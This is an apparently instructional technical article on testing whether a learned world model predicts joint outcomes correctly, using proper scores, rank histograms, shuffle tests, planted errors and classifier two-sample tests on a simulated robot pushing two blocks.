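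A verifier can approve a dangerous plan if its proof is correct but its world model is wrong. For the two cars on a possibly icy road, multiplying the marginals gave a 0.08% chance that both fail to stop, while the actual chance was 0.41%. A verifier with a limit of 0.1% would wrongly approve the crossing. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 163 works, calls a model error "decision-critical" if it changes a safety-relevant choice, such as which plans are acceptable. With a limit of 1%, the same error would not change the decision, because both figures are below the limit.

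According to the survey, a formal guarantee holds only under its own assumptions about states, dynamics and disturbances. The survey also notes that better calibration supports safe planning but doesn't prove that a plan is safe, and that a plan with no violations in the model can still be unsafe if the model leaves out the relevant event. Planners make this worse by favoring actions whose outcomes the model predicts too favorably.

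By Pinsker's inequality, the real chance of a crash exceeds the predicted one by at most √(d_KL/2), where d_KL is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the model's. For this bound to guarantee a gap of at most one in a million, the divergence over the whole trajectory must be at most 2 × 10⁻¹² nats, which no realistic test could confirm. The bound covers every possible event, so the error for crashes alone may be far smaller, but confirming that from data would take the millions of trips that the world model was meant to replace. A guarantee at that level has to rest on something more certain than a learned joint distribution, such as a physical limit on how fast a car can go.

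Developers can also put a separate monitor between the planner and the motors to block actions that break a fixed rule. Wang and colleagues accept that such a monitor can keep behavior within bounds if it has the authority to intervene, but it doesn't certify the model behind the plans. They warn that prediction and evaluation can fail together when they share data or internal representations. If a planner and a verifier each miss 1% of dangerous situations and their errors are independent, both would miss 0.01%. If they use the same world model, they may miss the same situations, and the figure could be as high as 1%.

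## How can a world model's joint predictions be tested, step by step?

A simulated robot arm uses a flat bar to push two blocks, A and B, side by side across a table. When the bar stops, the blocks slide a little farther. The robot then has to lift both in one grip, which works only if neither is more than 2 centimeters ahead of the other. Each block travels 30 centimeters on average, with a standard deviation of 2 centimeters. Some tables are more slippery than others, which affects both blocks and gives their distances a correlation of 0.8. The world model under test predicts the right Gaussian distribution for each block's distance but treats the two distances as independent.

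### Step 1: Choose what the plan depends on

The evaluator starts from the plan and its reward, and lists every quantity and event that could change the result. Here the list includes the final gap between the blocks and whether either block goes over the edge of the table, 4 centimeters beyond the average stopping point. (An evaluator would not know the "true" column of this table.)

| Event | True probability | Model's probability |
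|---|---|---|
| Block A falls off | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| At least one block falls off | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| Both blocks fall off | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| The blocks end close enough to lift | 89% | 52% |

If the robot can correct its push halfway, the list should also include whatever the robot would observe before correcting. The evaluator should fix the list before seeing any scores. Otherwise, the evaluator could easily pick the quantities on which a favorite model does well.

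### Step 2: Collect outcomes

A simulator can return to the same state and run the same action many times. This works exactly only if the saved state contains everything that affects what happens next. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, rebuilt the survival game Crafter so that the probabilities for the next state depend only on an explicit state and the action. They also wrote more than 30 short scenarios that reliably trigger particular events, because random play might miss rare or important ones.

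If resetting the simulator restores the table's friction along with the blocks, every repetition has the same friction. The blocks' distances are then uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of only 0.9 centimeters. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model captures the dependence correctly but predicts far too much spread. Because the robot doesn't know the friction, a fair test uses a new value for every repetition, drawn from the range of tables the robot could face.

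A real robot gets one outcome per start, which is not enough to measure a correlation, but the evaluator can average scores over many starts. Pushes on the same table share its friction, so they are not independent. Howard and Barnes had a similar problem with weekly sea-level forecasts, and computed their confidence intervals by resampling blocks of three consecutive weeks instead of single weeks. For the robot, the evaluator would resample whole tables, keeping each table's pushes together.

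### Step 3: Check the marginals

Errors in the marginals can look like errors in dependence. The independent model predicts a standard deviation of 2.8 centimeters for the gap, but the true value is 1.3. A model with the correct correlation of 0.8 would make the same prediction if its standard deviation for each block were 4.5 centimeters instead of 2. Checking the gap alone can't distinguish these two models, but checking each block's marginal can.

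The usual check is a rank histogram. With 19 rollouts per case, the real distance can fall into any of 20 positions among the predicted ones. If the rollouts come from the right distribution, each position should occur in 5% of cases. A U-shaped histogram means the real distance is too often near or beyond the lowest or highest prediction, so the model's spread is too narrow. A hump in the middle means the spread is too wide, and a slope means the predictions are too high or too low on average.

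A flat histogram doesn't rule out errors that cancel. If the model sends light blocks too far and heavy ones not far enough, the combined histogram can still look acceptable, so the evaluator should also make separate histograms for different kinds of cases. If the marginals are wrong, the evaluator can correct them while keeping the rollouts' rank order, as weather services do, and then test the remaining dependence.

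### Step 4: Score the joint prediction

The energy and variogram scores can now compare complete outcomes. Ignoring the correlation raises the expected energy score of the two final positions by 3%, but it can raise scores for derived quantities, such as the gap, much more.

Pic and colleagues give a general recipe for such scores. The evaluator chooses a function T that turns a complete outcome into the quantity of interest, applies it to every rollout and to the real outcome, and scores the results:

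S_T(F, y) = S(T(F), T(y)),

where F is the forecast, y is the outcome and S is any proper score, such as the CRPS. They call this the transformation principle. It keeps the score proper because, if F is the true distribution of outcomes, then T(F) is the true distribution of the gap, and no other forecast of the gap can have a lower expected score. The new score usually isn't strictly proper, since many joint distributions give the same distribution of gaps. It is guaranteed to stay strictly proper if S is strictly proper and T loses no information.

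Under the aggregation principle, a weighted sum of proper scores is proper as long as no weight is negative, because the true distribution minimizes every term in expectation. If one term with a positive weight is strictly proper, so is the sum. The variogram score uses both principles. It raises the absolute gap between each pair of quantities to a power, scores the forecast of each result by squared error, and adds up the scores.

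The evaluator has to transform each rollout before averaging, in this case by taking the larger of the two blocks' distances. If the evaluator instead averaged each block's distance first, the larger average would be compared, by squared error, with the distance of whichever block actually went farther. Each block travels 30 centimeters on average, but the block that goes farther in a given trial travels 30.5 on average. A model could therefore improve its score by incorrectly predicting 30.5 for both blocks.

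With the correct order, the independent model gets these results:

| Quantity scored with the CRPS | True distribution | Model's distribution | Increase in expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of one block | standard deviation 2.0 cm | standard deviation 2.0 cm | none |
| Sum of the distances | standard deviation 3.8 cm | standard deviation 2.8 cm | 2% |
| Distance of the farther block | average 30.5 cm | average 31.1 cm | 6% |
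| Gap (A minus B) | standard deviation 1.3 cm | standard deviation 2.8 cm | 23% |

Some derived quantities, such as the expected number of blocks that fall off, depend only on the marginals and so contain no information about dependence. Pic and colleagues encountered this problem with wind forecasts for central Europe. One of their scores compared the average predicted share of locations above a wind threshold with the real share. It gave identical results for two forecasts that contained the same values at each location but combined them differently. Scoring the whole distribution of the share would have avoided this.

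To test dependence over time, the evaluator can score the model's predictions of the time to first failure, such as the first step at which a block leaves its planned track. Two models with the same failure rate at every step can predict very different times, depending on whether failures at different steps occur in the same rollouts.

It also helps to score small groups of neighboring quantities, not just the whole outcome. In one simulation, Pic and colleagues tested forecasts for a 20 × 20 grid on 500 outcomes. The energy score for the whole grid did not significantly distinguish the true forecast from ones that were too rough or too smooth, but the average energy score over small patches did, for every patch size they tried. However, patches miss long-range errors. On the real wind data, ensemble copula coupling had the better energy score for the whole region, while the Schaake shuffle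 had the better score for 3 × 3 patches. For a robot, the equivalent of a patch is a few consecutive steps.

### Step 5: Shuffle the samples

The shuffle test that Howard and Barnes used on sea-level forecasts also works for rollouts. The evaluator should run it in two ways:

- Across variables: reassign block B's complete paths among the rollouts at random, which removes the link between the blocks.
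- Across time: at each step, reassign the positions of both blocks together. The blocks keep their relation at every moment, but the link between one step and the next disappears.

The evaluator then scores the original and the shuffled rollouts against the same outcomes. For the independent model, shuffling across variables does not change the score on average. A better model, with a correlation of 0.4 (half the true value), has an expected CRPS of 0.78 centimeters for the gap, which shuffling raises to 0.88. The model's dependence improves its score, but a perfect forecast would score 0.71. A model that beats its shuffled version has therefore learned some useful dependence, but may not have learned the right amount.

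If shuffling improves the score, the model's predicted dependence is worse than assuming independence. If shuffling doesn't change the score, either the dependence doesn't matter for that quantity or the score can't detect it. Deliberately introducing errors helps distinguish these two cases.

### Step 6: Plant known errors

Finding no error is informative only if the test would have caught an error had there been one. To check this, the evaluator takes a large set of simulator outcomes and uses some as the "real" outcomes and the rest as a perfect forecast. Scoring this forecast shows how much scores vary by chance. The evaluator then adds errors of known size to the forecast. Shuffling block B's distances among a random half of the samples cuts the correlation from 0.8 to 0.4 without changing the marginals, and shuffling them among all the samples removes the correlation. The evaluator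 repeats the test many times, with as many outcomes and rollouts as are available for the real test, and counts how often it detects each error.

Without a simulator, the evaluator can use the model's own rollouts in both roles, after reordering them to produce the correlation of interest. This assumes the model's marginals are close to correct.

For the two blocks, we can calculate the answer directly with the statistical power formula that Marcotte and colleagues used. The table shows roughly how many independent outcomes the evaluator needs to detect the error 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate and unlimited rollouts.

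| Correlation in the forecast (true value 0.8) | Scoring the gap | Scoring the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 220 |
| 0.4 | 32 | 1,000 |

With 30 outcomes, an evaluator would probably catch either error by scoring the gap but miss both by scoring the sum. With few rollouts, the numbers would be higher.

Testing many quantities also produces false alarms. Ten independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This lowers the power of each test, so the evaluator should plant errors with the correction in place. The evaluator should also keep the list from Step 1 short, because each added test lowers the power further.

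### Step 7: Compare decisions

The last step tests whether the error would change what the robot does. Suppose the robot can also push the blocks one at a time, which takes longer and leaves them close enough to lift in 75% of attempts. The model predicts that pushing them together would work only 52% of the time, so a planner would push them separately. Pushing them together would really work 89% of the time, so the wrong correlation lowers the robot's chance of success by 14 percentage points. If pushing them separately worked 40% or 95% of the time, the planner would make the right choice despite the error.

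The evaluator can measure this without knowing the true probabilities by running both plans many times in the simulator. With 100 runs of each plan, the estimated success rates are uncertain by about 3 percentage points for one and 4 for the other. The comparison should include the plans the planner ranks highest, since those may differ from the ones in the test data.

Khan and colleagues made this kind of comparison for three tasks in Crafter. For each task they ran two plans, such as fighting zombies with or without first making a sword, ten times each in their learned model and in the real game. The model ranked the better plan higher in all three tasks. That is encouraging for plans of about 18 steps, but guessing would also get all three right one time in eight.

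The comparison is also a weak test of joint predictions. Given the current state and action, Khan and colleagues' model draws every feature of the next state independently. In another test, the model ranked 7 to 11 candidate next states, all but one of which broke the game's rules. It ranked the real next state first only 19% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a random model. A model can therefore choose correctly between very different plans even when the predictions behind those choices contain large errors.

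### Rank histograms for several quantities

A bad joint score doesn't show what kind of error caused it. A rank histogram can help identify the error. To build one, the evaluator uses a function called a pre-rank to reduce each outcome to a single number, then records where the real outcome's number falls among those of the rollouts.

Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, recommend simple pre-ranks that are easy to interpret. For the blocks, the size of the gap is a natural choice. Under the independent model, the real gap is smaller than a random rollout's gap 73% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from a calibrated model, so low ranks are too common and the histogram slopes downward. This slope shows that the predicted gaps are too large.

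Older pre-ranks summarize all the quantities together. The average rank, for example, is the mean of an outcome's ranks on the separate quantities. *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms* (Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz, 2013) explains why it responds to correlation. Suppose ten quantities always rise and fall together in reality but vary independently in the model. In a rollout, high and low ranks mostly cancel, so the average stays near the middle. In the real outcome, all ten ranks are the same, so their average has about ten times the variance. The real outcome therefore ranks near the top or bottom too often, which makes the histogram U-shaped.

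A U shape thus means that the model's correlations are too weak. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, label it the opposite way, but the forecast they call too strongly correlated has the weaker correlations under their own formula. The average rank also gives a U shape when the marginals are too narrow, so they suggest checking the marginals first.

Other pre-ranks have different blind spots:

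- Band depth measures how central an outcome is among the rollouts. It can't distinguish a forecast that is too narrow from one that is biased.
- The multivariate rank counts the rollouts that are no higher than the outcome in every quantity. With many quantities there are almost none, so most ranks are ties, which the method breaks at random. In a test by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues with 15 quantities, the histogram was almost flat even though the forecast had only half the correct spread.
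- Allen and colleagues' pre-rank for dependence divides the average squared gap between neighboring quantities by the variance across all of them. With only two quantities this ratio is always the same, so it would be useless for the blocks' final positions. It needs a longer list, such as one block's positions over 20 steps.

Allen and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors in the mean, variance and correlation of ten simulated quantities. None of the older pre-ranks could distinguish all three kinds of error, but a set of simple pre-ranks, one for each kind, largely could. They then took European wind data that Pic and colleagues later used, corrected each location's forecast and restored the ensemble's rank order. This made the band-depth histogram nearly flat, but the dependence histogram still showed that the forecasts underestimated how closely neighboring locations were related,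 so a flat histogram is evidence only about the feature its pre-rank measures.

For two quantities, Leutbecher and colleagues plot both ranks on a grid instead of using a pre-rank. If the quantities are correlated, even a correct forecast gives an uneven grid, so they build a reference by treating each ensemble member in turn as the outcome. For the blocks, the independent model's reference would be flat, while the real outcomes would cluster along the diagonal.

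An evaluator who keeps collecting data can turn any one-dimensional rank histogram into a running test. Allen and colleagues use e-values, which measure evidence as a bet against the model. With 19 rollouts, a correct model puts the real outcome in each of 20 positions with probability 5%. If earlier cases suggest that the lowest position has a probability of 10%, then another outcome there multiplies the evidence by 10/5 = 2. An outcome in a position that now looks less likely than 5% reduces the evidence. Unlike in an ordinary test, the evaluator can stop at any time, and rejecting the model once the evidence reaches 20 carries at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a correct one. Multiplying the evidence in this way requires each outcome to arrive before the next forecast, so overlapping forecasts need a correction.

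### Classifiers that try to tell rollouts from reality

A classifier can detect errors that the evaluator did not think to test for, using the procedure in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016). The evaluator mixes equal numbers of real outcomes and model rollouts, trains the classifier on part of the data to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the model is perfect, the accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n held-out examples. With 200 held-out examples, an accuracy above about 56% is significant at the 5% level.

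The best possible classifier for the two blocks reaches 69% accuracy. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, detecting the error 80% of the time takes about 40 held-out examples, plus those used for training. A classifier that sees only one block stays at 50%, confirming that the difference is in how the blocks vary together. The examples that the classifier labels correctly with the most confidence also show where the model goes wrong. Many of them would be rollouts with the blocks far apart.

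The result depends heavily on the classifier. A linear classifier on the two distances reaches at most 59% accuracy, and the evaluator would then need about 180 held-out examples. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) shows that a poorly chosen network, or too little data, can leave the accuracy at 50% even when the distributions differ. A more flexible classifier may detect more of the difference, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer examples for the test. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) proposes a variant that has more statistical power with weak classifiers.

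High accuracy can also mislead. If the simulator rounds distances to the nearest millimeter and the model doesn't, a classifier could tell their outputs apart almost perfectly by a difference that doesn't affect the plan. Bischoff and colleagues warn that with many quantities, accuracy can be high even for a good model. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) points out that accuracy doesn't measure statistical significance. With 10,000 held-out examples, for instance, even 53% accuracy is six standard deviations above chance.

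When cases start from different states, the classifier should also receive the starting state and the action. Otherwise, a model that overestimates the correlation for light blocks and underestimates it for heavy ones might pass. All outcomes from the same starting state should go into the same set, either training or test, so that the classifier can't succeed by memorizing starting states.

### What no data can settle

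The robot can push the blocks with the bar or drag them with a hook, but not both at once. Suppose pushing fails 30% of the time and dragging fails 40% of the time. By the Fréchet bounds, the chance that both would have failed on the same occasion is between 0% and 30%. More trials can't narrow this range, because each trial shows the outcome of only one action.

*Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) gives the general result. If the data include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, they determine the distribution of outcomes under each action, but they only bound the joint distribution across actions. Recording more about each case can tighten the bounds. Suppose half of all tables are slippery, pushing fails on 60% of those and dragging on 80%, and neither fails on the other tables. The chance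 that both would fail is then between 40% and 60% on a slippery table, and between 20% and 30% overall. If the data didn't record which tables were slippery, the overall bounds would be 0% and 30%. Tightening the bounds further requires assumptions about outcomes that nobody observes, such as the two conditions used to derive the bounds in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026).

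A simulator does not solve the problem. It can return to the same state and try the other action with the same random numbers, but the result depends on how its programmers used those numbers. Two simulators can give identical outcome probabilities for each action and still differ in how often both actions would fail.

The planner doesn't need this part of the joint distribution. The robot takes only one action at a time, so a plan's expected reward depends only on the outcomes of the actions in that plan. The missing part matters for questions asked afterward, such as whether dragging would have worked when pushing failed.

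Dependence that comes from shared ignorance is different, because the table stays the same after the first attempt. To test whether a model captures it, the evaluator can try both actions on each of many tables, pushing once, putting the blocks back and then dragging once. The model has to predict both results together before either attempt. If the noise in the two attempts is independent, both fail on 24% of tables, while multiplying the marginal failure probabilities gives 12%.

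The test assumes that the first attempt doesn't change the table, for instance by polishing it. Reversing the order of the attempts on half of the tables would help check this. The evaluator also needs many tables, because a thousand attempts on one table would still give only one draw of friction.
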